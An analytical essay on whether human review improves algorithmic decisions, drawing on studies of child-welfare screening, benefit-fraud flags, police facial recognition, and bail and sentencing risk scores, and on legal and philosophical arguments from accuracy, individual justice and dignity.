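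The two analyses disagree on whether the tool alone or workers using it made more mistakes. In the original, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and workers using it for 46.5 per cent. After the corrections, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They add that accuracy here means correctly predicting the tool's own targets, which workers were not trying to predict, and that the decision to investigate can itself affect whether the authorities later remove a child.

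### A randomised trial in Colorado

A field experiment avoids some of these difficulties by looking at the children's health. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; latest version February 2026) studied a large Colorado county that was adopting a similar tool. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county randomly divided 4,681 reported children, by household, into two groups. The staff who decided on investigations could see risk scores for only one group. Each score, from 1 to 20, indicated the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Grimon and Mills then traced the children through statewide hospital records.

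Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just large enough to be statistically significant. The county investigated about the same share of children in both groups, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate.

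The staff were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score than when they could not, so they did not achieve this by following it. Notes from their meetings suggest that seeing the score drew their attention to things it left out, such as custody and recent changes at home. The staff also had information about the current allegation, which the tool lacked.

The most useful result for a defender of human review concerns children who had the highest score, 20, but whom staff decided not to investigate. The harm these children later suffered was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when staff could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Staff who saw a score of 20 and overrode it were mostly passing over children who came to no unusual harm. The difference is only marginally significant, but it is among the few field results that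 evaluate overrides using later outcomes.

However, people made the decisions in both groups of the trial, so it measures what an algorithm adds to human review, not what human review adds to an algorithm. State law requires the county to investigate some allegations whatever the score, so the county could not let the tool decide alone, and Grimon and Mills had to simulate that case. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that mostly favoured the tool where it would have disagreed with the staff. Staff with the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, unless investigations have implausibly large benefits, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's abstract states that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, which is a firmer claim than this estimate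 supports.

The simulation gives clearer results on who would have been investigated. The tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the staff did without it. But staff without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and this gap largely disappeared when they could see the score. The size of that change is uncertain because the study included only 170 Black children. Still, reviewers can make errors that the machine helps correct.

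The trial also offers limited support for the defence of individual review, because teams of about five people made these decisions and had to agree unanimously. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals. A benefits officer who reviews flagged claims alone has no colleague to point out what she has overlooked.

### Wrong flags in British housing benefit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used software to flag housing benefit claims at high risk of fraud or error. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), official figures showed that two-thirds of the claims it flagged over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation.

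A defender can count these as catches on a very large scale. If investigators had treated every flag as proof, those people might have lost money they were entitled to. A human check is plainly worth having when two flags in three are wrong. The department used its software to flag cases for checking, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency used its software to accuse claimants of fraud.

The example supports the critics equally well, though. The investigation itself harmed the claimants, who had little money and much to lose, and the investigator could clear them only after it had begun. In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch accuses the department of bold claims and poor performance, and argues that its reliance on new technology pushes aside the rights of people who are already disadvantaged. The investigators'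 work did not address that complaint, since clearing one claimant does not stop the software from flagging the next.

The figures also don't show what share of the software's errors investigators caught. They include the claims that investigators cleared, but if an investigator wrongly found an honest claimant at fault, the figures would list that case among the software's successes. To find such cases, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the claims in which investigators found the claimant at fault.

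### London's street trials

Live facial recognition is a more direct test, because officers can stop the person and check their identity. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments in which cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software found a likely match, officers in a control room compared the two photographs and decided whether the match was credible. If they decided it was, colleagues on the street tried to stop the person.

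Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches, of which officers judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 confirmed eight matches and disproved 14. The ratio of 26 to eight is consistent with Green's statement that the police judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were, although some of the four people who were not checked may have been on the watchlist. The table shows a change over time that these totals do not reflect.

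| Deployments | Matches | Rejected | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped | Lost in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June and July 2018 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Soho, December 2018 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford, January and February 2019 | 23 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

At Stratford the officers accepted every match, though all of them were wrong. Their briefings had told them to use their own judgement, but one had also described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. They first rejected a match in the third deployment, because the woman in the watchlist photograph was much older than the person on camera. From then on they rejected matches regularly, sometimes because the two photographs showed people of different sexes.

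If every match the officers rejected was wrong, and the four lost people are set aside, the officers caught 16 of 30 wrong matches, or 53 per cent. With so few cases, the usual margin of error runs from about 36 to 70 per cent. The true rate is probably lower than 53 per cent, because some of the rejected matches may have been correct, and nobody stopped those people to find out who they were.

At least one rejection was mistaken. At Romford the control room dismissed a match as not credible, but officers on the street stopped the man anyway, and he was on the watchlist. In Soho, officers in the van were beginning to think a match was wrong because of an apparent age difference, but a colleague had already left to stop the man, who turned out to be wanted. Of the eight correct matches that the police confirmed, reviewers rejected one and came close to rejecting another.

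The way the police organised the work also undid some of the catches. At Romford, street officers carried handheld devices that received matches at the same time as the control room, partly to provide a second check. But street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they often pursued ones it had rejected. Fussey and Murray count three people at the last deployment whom street officers wrongly stopped after the control room had rejected the match. Without those stops, officers would have caught 11 of the 15 wrong matches at Romford instead of eight.

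Fussey and Murray call this tendency a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the van disagreed about a match, their policy was to stop the person. They sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still deliberating, and those colleagues tried to stop the person every time, even if the officers in the van eventually decided against the match. Time pressure explains much of this, because a suspect in a crowd may be gone in seconds. But these practices make the reviewers' judgement of the photographs look worse than it often was.

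### The arrest in Detroit

The wrongful arrest in Detroit came after a slower process that involved more people. In October 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop. An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The examiner's report carried a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not been in the shop. She picked out Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours.

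The line-up added almost nothing to the software's match, although the process nominally included several human checks. The software had selected Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, so a person who compared the same video with his photograph was likely to see the same resemblance. A detective could have tested the match against new evidence by establishing where Williams was on the day of the theft. The Allegheny workers did have other evidence, from the call and the county's records, and the Colorado teams had the current allegation.

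### Why a list of catches does not give a catch rate

The best-known case of a person catching a machine's error is that of Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was right, although he later said he had not been certain. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

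Petrov's decision proves that a person under extreme pressure can reject a false alarm that a machine reports with high confidence, but not that another officer would have done so, or that Petrov would have done so twice. Even a reviewer who catches only one error in ten will produce a memorable story if she sees enough errors. People retell Petrov's story because it ended well, but dismissing small alarms would have been disastrous if the five reported missiles had been real.

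Adding more stories doesn't solve the problem, because which cases become public has little to do with how often each kind happens. When a benefits officer ignores a bad flag and pays a claim, usually nobody records that the software was wrong. If she follows the flag, the mistake becomes public only if the claimant can prove it and finds someone to listen. Neither Petrov's case nor Williams's is a good measure of how often reviewers catch errors. If the facial recognition software was wrong as often as Detroit's police chief said, staff must have discarded or failed to pursue many false matches that never became public.

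Stories about human review don't show how many machine errors reviewers approved or how many correct outputs they changed. Of the cases here, only Allegheny comes close to providing both counts, and only if the tool's intended score is treated as correct. The London case provides part of the first count and almost none of the second. The British figures, though large, provide neither.

The errors that reviewers caught are enough to refute the claim that reviewers make no difference. In real cases, call workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This is evidence against the view that people always defer to a machine. Green claims only that people cannot *reliably* correct algorithms, and he already treats Allegheny as an exception. To show that such exceptions are common, defenders of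 human review would need comparable rates from many agencies, and the agencies hold the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues could calculate the Allegheny rates only because the county disclosed that its software had gone wrong, and they note that few organisations choose to disclose such errors.

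## Discretion for cases the model did not anticipate

Some defenders of human review justify it by its value in unusual cases, rather than by how many errors reviewers catch. They argue that a model applies patterns from past cases and cannot take into account a fact for which it has no input, however important, whereas a person can. On this view, a reviewer may be worth having even if she adds nothing in ordinary cases.

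The argument has a predictive version and a moral version. The predictive version is that a reviewer who has relevant information the model lacks will sometimes forecast better than the model. The moral version is that people have a claim to a judgement of their own situation, whether or not it improves the forecast. Data on how judges use risk scores can test the predictive version fairly directly, but the moral version only in part.

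### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of the predictive version in the 1950s. Suppose a sociologist's equation uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to give a 90 per cent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would then set the equation aside, because a broken leg settles the question but is too rare for anyone to have included it in the equation.

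In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a program calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a place that has no blood to give. A doctor who knows that the assumption is wrong for a patient can adjust the estimate or change the treatment.

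Similar cases turn up in court files. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. One defendant had missed a court date, which normally counts against release. According to the magistrate's notes, he explained that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond, which requires no money up front. The county's data did not include the earlier custody. Unlike with a broken leg, though, the magistrate learned this fact from the defendant and had to decide whether to believe him.

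A model may fit someone badly for reasons other than a missing fact. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes three. People like that person may be rare in the model's training data. The model may be too simple for the real pattern, as when it fits a straight line to a curve. Or an agency may use the model in a place or period unlike the one the data came from. A reviewer has no obvious advantage in these three cases, because the person's file may look ordinary. The broken-leg argument therefore covers only some of the people a model fits badly.

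### Seeing too many broken legs

Meehl did not intend his example to justify general discretion. He had compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. In a later paper he wrote that clinicians should very seldom set a formula aside. He feared that clinicians who felt free to do so would find exceptions like the broken leg too often. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* that clinicians who could depart from a statistical conclusion did identify too many exceptions, so that their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones.

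This can happen to a perceptive reviewer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hypothetical cases contain a real broken leg and she spots all of them. In 50 others, she mistakenly thinks she sees one, and the model is right in 40 of those. If she overrides the model in all 60 cases, she corrects 20 outputs and spoils 40. The agency would make fewer errors without her, even though she missed no real broken legs.

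Bail judges seem to behave much as Meehl feared. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well judges in one American city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they developed statistical methods to estimate accuracy without that information. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

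The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than others to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This supports both Meehl's example and his warning. Some judges use private information well, but a mandate that gives every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm also covers the other 90 per cent.

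The ten per cent figure is a share of judges, not of overrides, so even a judge who does badly overall may have made some excellent exceptions. The study also covers a single city and measures accuracy by the outcome the algorithm was built to predict. But unlike most studies of automation bias, it provides direct evidence on the claim, and that evidence counts against the claim for most of the judges.

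Judges may also override for reasons unrelated to the defendant. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, newspapers may name the judge, but nobody will hear about a harmless person the judge jailed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence consistent with this worry in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), a study of Kentucky. Judges there already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations for cases below a certain score, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

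Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, judges had earlier been harsh in some cases to protect themselves, not because of any special fact about the defendant. This also complicates the idea of the moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a machine, because in Kentucky some of the blame for judges' mistakes may have shifted to the machine.

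### How often judges rely on particulars

The Harris County study gives a rough idea of how often unrecorded facts affect decisions. Manchanda and colleagues analysed 22,361 cases heard by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, they generated every small decision tree that predicted the magistrate's rulings with close to the best accuracy. A decision tree is a short flowchart of questions about recorded facts, such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. They then looked for rulings that none of the trees could predict.

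About 18 per cent of rulings fell into this group, and the share ranged from 2 to 33 per cent across magistrates. The researchers read the records of 100 of them. Every one resulted from a mistake on a form, information from outside the county, or details of the case that the data lacked. In two family assault cases with the same legal classification, the magistrate granted a personal bond in only one, because the violence in the other was worse.

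These results count against the suspicion that judges who break their own pattern are acting on a whim. But the researchers learned the reasons largely from what the magistrates wrote, and a magistrate can write a good reason for a poor decision. The study did not follow defendants to see whether the unusual rulings turned out better. The form errors were not discretion. None of the rulings was an override, because the magistrates were not reviewing an algorithm.

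Once the researchers had set the unpredictable cases aside, the remaining rulings were much more mechanical. A single small decision tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. The magistrates had full discretion and had heard from both a prosecutor and a public defender, but they mostly decided as if applying a few rules about the defendant's record.

### Overrides that rest on values

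An override can be defensible even when the model has all the facts. Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for certain non-violent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences, but found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who had a high risk of reoffending.

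The judges were responding to age, which is already one of the most important inputs to the score, rather than to private information. The score treats youth as a sign of danger, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The judges' decisions were repeatedly wrong as predictions, but each may have been right about what the defendant deserved. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' mistakes by ignoring such conflicts between goals. That caution also applies to bail, though less strongly, because the judge's main task there is to predict whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble.

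Reuben Binns has developed the moral version of the argument most carefully. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns 2022) centres on individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

His reasoning is clearest in an earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Aristotle is famous for the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, but he also held that no general statement can be right about some matters, including human behaviour. A model always generalises. Once its developers have chosen the inputs and trained it, any two people with the same recorded features get the same result, based on how earlier people with those features behaved. Adding inputs makes the groups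 smaller, but the model still treats each person as a member of one. A human reviewer can consider a new kind of information, or a mitigating circumstance that calls for a different kind of reasoning, and so can stop treating the case as a member of a group.

One objection is that people generalise too. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job is relying on what she believes about men with steady jobs. The decision trees from Harris County suggest that judges do this most of the time. Binns can reply that his claim is about what human judgement can do, not what it usually does, and that a model with fixed inputs cannot do the same. The reply is philosophically fair but less reassuring to a legislator, because a mandate for human review guarantees that a person is present, not that they will exercise this kind of judgement.

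The contrast between people and models has also become less sharp. It fits a risk score with a fixed list of inputs very well, but a language model can read a letter explaining why somebody missed a hearing, even if nobody designed it with that excuse in mind. Binns could still argue that the model generalises, since its answer depends on patterns in past text, but he could no longer argue that it has no way to receive the explanation.

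### The price of treating cases individually

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials such as teachers, police officers and social workers, who apply public policy to individuals. As Green recounts, Lipsky saw an essential paradox in their work. They must treat everybody equally by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

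Lipsky defended officials' discretion because the situations they face are often too complicated for a rulebook. But his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* also describes how officials with too many clients develop routines, sort people into rough types and save their attention for a few. A mandate may therefore preserve an official's freedom to consider each case individually, but she may have too many cases to use it.

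The freedom also leads to unequal treatment. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that a single magistrate gave them the same outcome 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The matching could use only recorded facts, so the cases may have differed in ways that justified different results. But this is also true of similar cases decided by one magistrate, so unrecorded differences cannot easily explain why agreement was so much lower between magistrates. The Virginia judges' leniency towards the young looks like a shared moral tradition, whereas a young defendant's treatment in Houston appears to depend heavily on which magistrate is sitting that day.

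Binns asks how individual justice can fit alongside consistency and non-discrimination, and points out that uneven use of human judgement may itself create inequities. If reviewers look closely at some people's cases but not others', individual justice becomes a benefit that an agency distributes unfairly. Crootof and colleagues make a related point about their transfusion example. Everyone's circumstances differ in some respect, so an agency that tailored every result would lose the consistency and efficiency it adopted the algorithm to gain. It would also lose some accuracy if its staff introduced errors.

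Cen and Raghavan offer a way to allocate limited attention across cases. They propose a right that forbids a decision-maker to presume that a rule suits the person in question. Before inflicting harm, she must be confident enough that this person is not an exception, and the confidence required rises with the harm. They ask how far the rule accounts for the person's circumstances (individualisation), how uncertain the prediction remains, and how much damage a wrong decision would do. The right does not entitle anyone to a favourable result, or even to a detailed review every time.

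Uncertainty is on this list because more information can't always remove it. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life, based on whether the child will one day commit murder. Even if the official knew everything that could be known at birth, too much would depend on what happened later. In such cases, they think the decision-maker should err towards less harm.

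One advantage of the right is that a court could apply it without knowing whether the original prediction was correct. A jailed defendant who cannot prove that he would have come to trial can still show that nobody considered whether the score suited him. The right also has some precedent. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty because sentencers have to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 the Court extended similar reasoning to life sentences without parole for juveniles. These cases concern the most severe punishments in American law, however, and give little help to someone who has lost a housing benefit.

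The right to be an exception does not necessarily require a human reviewer either. Cen and Raghavan apply it to decisions by machines as well as by people who use them, and a machine could satisfy part of it by declining to decide whenever its prediction was too uncertain. The broken leg example shows why that would not be enough. Meehl's equation still gives 90 per cent on the night of the accident because none of its variables reflects the fall, so somebody or something outside the model has to notice it.

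### Fix the model or stop using it

Green regards appeals to such overrides as an evasion. He argues that if an algorithm ignores something essential to a decision, the agency should change the algorithm or, if it cannot, stop using it. Leaving a reviewer to fill the gap will not work, in his view, because people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. In simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations.

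The field trial in Colorado is some evidence to the contrary, since notes from the child-welfare teams' meetings suggest that a risk score drew their attention to facts the score omitted. But those teams discussed each case together, so the finding may not apply to individual reviewers. The dilemma doesn't depend on the psychology anyway, because the question is why an agency that knows about a gap would not fix it.

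Defenders of discretion have no good answer when gaps are known and common, because the agency is then paying reviewers to make the same correction repeatedly instead of fixing its software. Magistrates in Harris County allow for the seriousness of an assault because the data include only its legal category. A county that wanted to build a risk score could start recording seriousness, and Manchanda and colleagues suggest something similar. A hospital could add a question about blood transfusions to its program.

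Other omissions are harder to fix because nobody knows about them yet. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker who could identify a rule's exceptions in advance would correct the rule for those people. The remaining exceptions are therefore the ones nobody identified. Adding inputs to cover more exceptions can also weaken a prediction. Suppose a medical program bases its prediction on past patients who resemble the current one. The more details it compares, the fewer patients match on all of them, and the less evidence supports the prediction. If the program had an input for every conceivable accident, it would have almost no patients to compare.

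This is a convincing reply to the demand that agencies fix the model. It also weakens the alternative demand, that they stop using it, because a ban on every rule with unforeseen exceptions would rule out much of ordinary law. Green does not need to defend such a ban, because his objection concerns criteria that officials must consider in a given decision, not freak events. Even where a trustworthy algorithm makes most of the decisions, he would allow humans what he calls a relatively supervisory role.

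That leaves Green closer to the defenders than his dilemma suggests. Unanticipated facts like Meehl's broken leg also arise in cases that usually need no discretion, such as when a claimant misses a routine deadline because she is in a coma. If Green allows a supervisor to handle those cases, the remaining dispute is whether the supervisor will recognise them and leave the others alone. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that an unrestricted power to override the model is a poor way to achieve this. A narrower power, available only when the reviewer can name a fact that the model did not use and explain why it matters, would fit Meehl's example much better. It would not protect the young defendants in Virginia, because the score had already counted their age. Leniency for youth requires a value judgment that applies to every young defendant, and Green is right that the people who adopt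 the tool should make it.

### What *Loomis* left to the judge

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a much looser approach in *State v. Loomis*. One of Eric Loomis's objections was that using a COMPAS score violated his right to an individualised sentence, because the score describes how groups of offenders behave. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but found no problem in Loomis's case because the judge had other information and could disagree with the score. In a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote, the court called COMPAS "merely one tool" and left judges free to use parts of the assessment and reject others. The Indiana Supreme Court had relied on judges' discretion in a similar way in 2010.

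Green calls this reasoning "contradictory and circular", because the court wanted scores to improve sentences but approved this score because it had not changed the sentence. The reasoning is more contradictory than circular. Green attributes it to wanting both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion without deciding where one should give way to the other.

The broken-leg argument could have supplied the missing decision. A judge might start from the score and depart from it when it omits something important about the defendant's circumstances. Both the score and the judge would then change some sentences, each for a reason. That arrangement is consistent, but the court would have had to admit that scores affect how long people spend in prison.

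The court relied instead on its list of written warnings, which apply to every defendant whom COMPAS scores. The warnings give a judge a reason to distrust the scores in general but don't help her identify which ones to reject. A judge who took them seriously might discount every score a little, or override a score whenever she disliked the result, and neither would amount to individual justice.

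### Hardship clauses

Legislators can provide for unforeseen cases with a hardship clause, an older and more precise form of discretion. It lets an official soften a rule or set it aside when strict application would be seriously unfair to someone. Unlike a general power to override, it permits only leniency, so an official cannot use it to jail a defendant whom the software would release. It also specifies what the official should look for, which the court in *Loomis* did not.

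The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gave these clauses new importance. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Under its strict approach, parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small administrative mistake or a small unpaid share of the childcare costs. Many families fell deeply into debt. The authority also used a risk model that treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor to select applications for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

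Parliament responded in 2020 with a law that added hardship provisions to the act governing income-related benefits. In 2023 the government consulted on a broader draft bill that would amend the country's general administrative law to better protect people against disproportionate decisions.

These reforms address a part of the process that most review mandates don't cover. An official who rejected the risk model's flag could spare a family an investigation. But she could do nothing for a parent who really had made a small mistake and faced an enormous bill, because the bill came from the repayment rule. To help that parent, she needed discretion over the consequences of the mistake.

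Officials do not always use the discretion a statute gives them, however. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, abandoned the strict approach and held that the existing law had allowed the tax authority to reduce repayments. Officials, not software, had adopted the strict reading, and judges had upheld it for years with the parents' files in front of them.

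## Dignity and the claim to be judged by a person

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, so she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and presents it as perhaps the most powerful expression of the public's fear of machine decisions.

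Taylor's complaint concerns accuracy, though, and a better database would have resolved it. Defenders of human review who appeal to dignity claim that she would have had a complaint even if the check had been right, because a fully automated decision can wrong someone by how it treats them, whatever the result. If they are right, catch rates and override statistics are not evidence for or against review, but they still have to explain what the wrong is and what a reviewer must do to avoid it.

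### Respect for someone who can explain himself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) offers one explanation in his Tanner Lectures. He argues that human dignity is a rank that societies once reserved for nobles and now extend to everyone. In a 1606 case, the Star Chamber held that officers in London had falsely imprisoned the Countess of Rutland over a debt, partly because her dignity as a countess protected her from arrest. Commoners had no such protection then, but the law now gives it to every debtor.

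Authorities in the old hierarchies did not take the word of people at the bottom seriously at all. Athenian courts required slaves to give evidence under torture. Waldron sees a hearing as another privilege of rank that everyone now holds. Both sides present evidence and argument, and the tribunal must respond to their arguments in the reasons it gives. In his view, hearings respect people "as beings capable of explaining themselves", unlike decisions about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, neither of which has a point of view.

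Applied to automated decisions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone to whom an official applies a rule usually has his own view of how it bears on what he did.
2. To respect him as a person, the official must pay attention to that view and answer it.
3. Software that decides from records alone does neither.
4. It therefore wrongs him, even if a fair hearing would have reached the same result.

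Waldron's argument, which was not about software, establishes that people are entitled to a hearing, but not that a human must conduct it. A language model can now read a claimant's statement and draft a decision that replies to each point. To deny that this counts as a hearing, a defender of human review must add that answering an argument requires understanding it or being open to persuasion by it, and that the model can do neither. Many people find this plausible, but it is a disputed claim about minds that is not part of Waldron's account of rank.

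The argument also covers only some existing human review. A reviewer who checks a flagged file doesn't hear from the person it concerns. The call workers in Allegheny County listened to the person reporting a family, not to the family. On Waldron's account, the parents could complain that nobody had heard them even though a human made the decision. A bail hearing at which the defendant or his lawyer speaks fits the account much better.

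Waldron also stresses that law relies on people to understand rules and apply them to their own conduct. He quotes the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought that judging someone by unpublished laws was an affront to his dignity as a responsible agent. A claimant cannot adjust his conduct to a fraud model whose criteria are secret. This part of Waldron's account has little to do with reviewers, since a reviewer who follows the secret score does nothing to fix the problem. Publishing the criteria might let claimants understand the rules and follow them.

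### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality. They set aside the argument that people catch errors machines miss, which they find plausible for now but expect to "wear thin as technology evolves". In a democracy, they argue, the people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, so that judge and judged could, in a meaningful sense, change places. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that other jurors could one day try her, so the verdict is something citizens do to one another as equals, and therefore a form of self-rule. A computer cannot be put on trial, so it stands outside this relationship however accurate its verdicts are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add that the legal system will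 be ready for machine judges when machines can also be defendants.

The criminal jury is their main example, and the argument weakens the less a decision-maker resembles a juror. A benefits officer may well need benefits one day, but a senior judge is unlikely to apply for bail. Much depends on what "could change places" means. If it means only that the same laws bind the judge, then every official qualifies, even one who has never imagined being a defendant, but many judges don't qualify if it means a real prospect of being in that position.

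Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility may be necessary while humans do the judging, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be restraint, since judges bound by the same law have a reason not to apply it cruelly. Software has no wish to exempt itself, so it may not need this check. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that self-rule is valuable in itself, so nothing else can replace it. If they are right, the reason for human judgement holds even where a machine would do more good. The disagreement is then about the value of equality between judge and judged, which data on outcomes cannot settle.

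In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Evidence from Kentucky is awkward for this argument, because judges there became more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency. Huq objects that mercy is by nature discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it and it makes a poor foundation for a right. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may still have a right to have someone with the power to grant one read his petition.

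### Automated judgement as an affront

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares the history of data protection law in Europe and the United States. European law came to include a right to a human in the loop, to protect the dignity of the person whose data a computer processes. American law instead promoted full automation, to establish and celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers.

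Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *Automating Society 2019* that French lawmakers set out in 1978 to ban automated decision-making unconditionally, and that the same law prohibited credit scores. The police seem to have felt only loosely bound by it, since a parliamentary review in 2011 found that over a quarter of their databases had lacked legal authorisation. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio interpret the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in a similar spirit, as a way to put constitutional values such as human autonomy into practice.

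The underlying argument starts from the premise that a person is more than the data others hold about him. On this view, deciding something important about him by processing those data alone treats him as an object, which is an affront even if the result is correct. Waldron's account requires him to have something to add to the file, but this one does not. It also doesn't matter whether his judge could ever be in his position. This version can therefore support review by someone who reads the file at her desk, provided she considers the person it describes.

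It is also the hardest version to defend to anyone who doesn't already share it. Of Jones's two legal cultures, one regarded similar machines as an insult and the other as a guarantee of fairness. That difference does not make the European view mistaken, since manners also vary between countries and it is still wrong to insult someone by the conventions he lives under. But if the affront depends on convention, it may disappear when the convention changes. Huq suggests that what people now find dehumanising will seem "merely sensible and mundane" to their children. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, which endorses his view, also suggests that public preferences for human decisions may give way in time.

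### Huq's case against a general right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind state action, and wider social effects. He finds that none justifies a general right.

He objects that defenders assume without evidence that a human decision-maker respects people more than a machine does. Welfare applicants may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them. Impersonal software spares them that. People also can't count on understanding a human's reasons, since ordinary defendants find the criminal justice system about as baffling as they would an algorithm.

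Waldron's account strengthens this objection. He counts laws against discrimination among the ways law protects dignity, and cites the South African Constitutional Court's refusal to tolerate distinctions that treat people as "second class citizens". An official who listens politely to a Black applicant and then marks her down for her race has denied her equal rank. In the Colorado trial, showing staff a risk score largely closed the racial gap in how often they investigated low-risk children. An accurate machine may therefore protect a person's equal standing but leave what he has to say unanswered. Anyone who defends human review on grounds of dignity has to weigh equal standing against being heard, and it isn't obvious that being heard should always take priority.

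Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human judgement do not show that machines would judge better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A defender could add that an official who humiliates a claimant has failed at something she was able to do, so the agency should improve its hearings instead of abolishing them. This is a good answer where the agency has the money, but in the mass systems Huq has in mind, such as welfare, the realistic alternative to software may be a hurried official.

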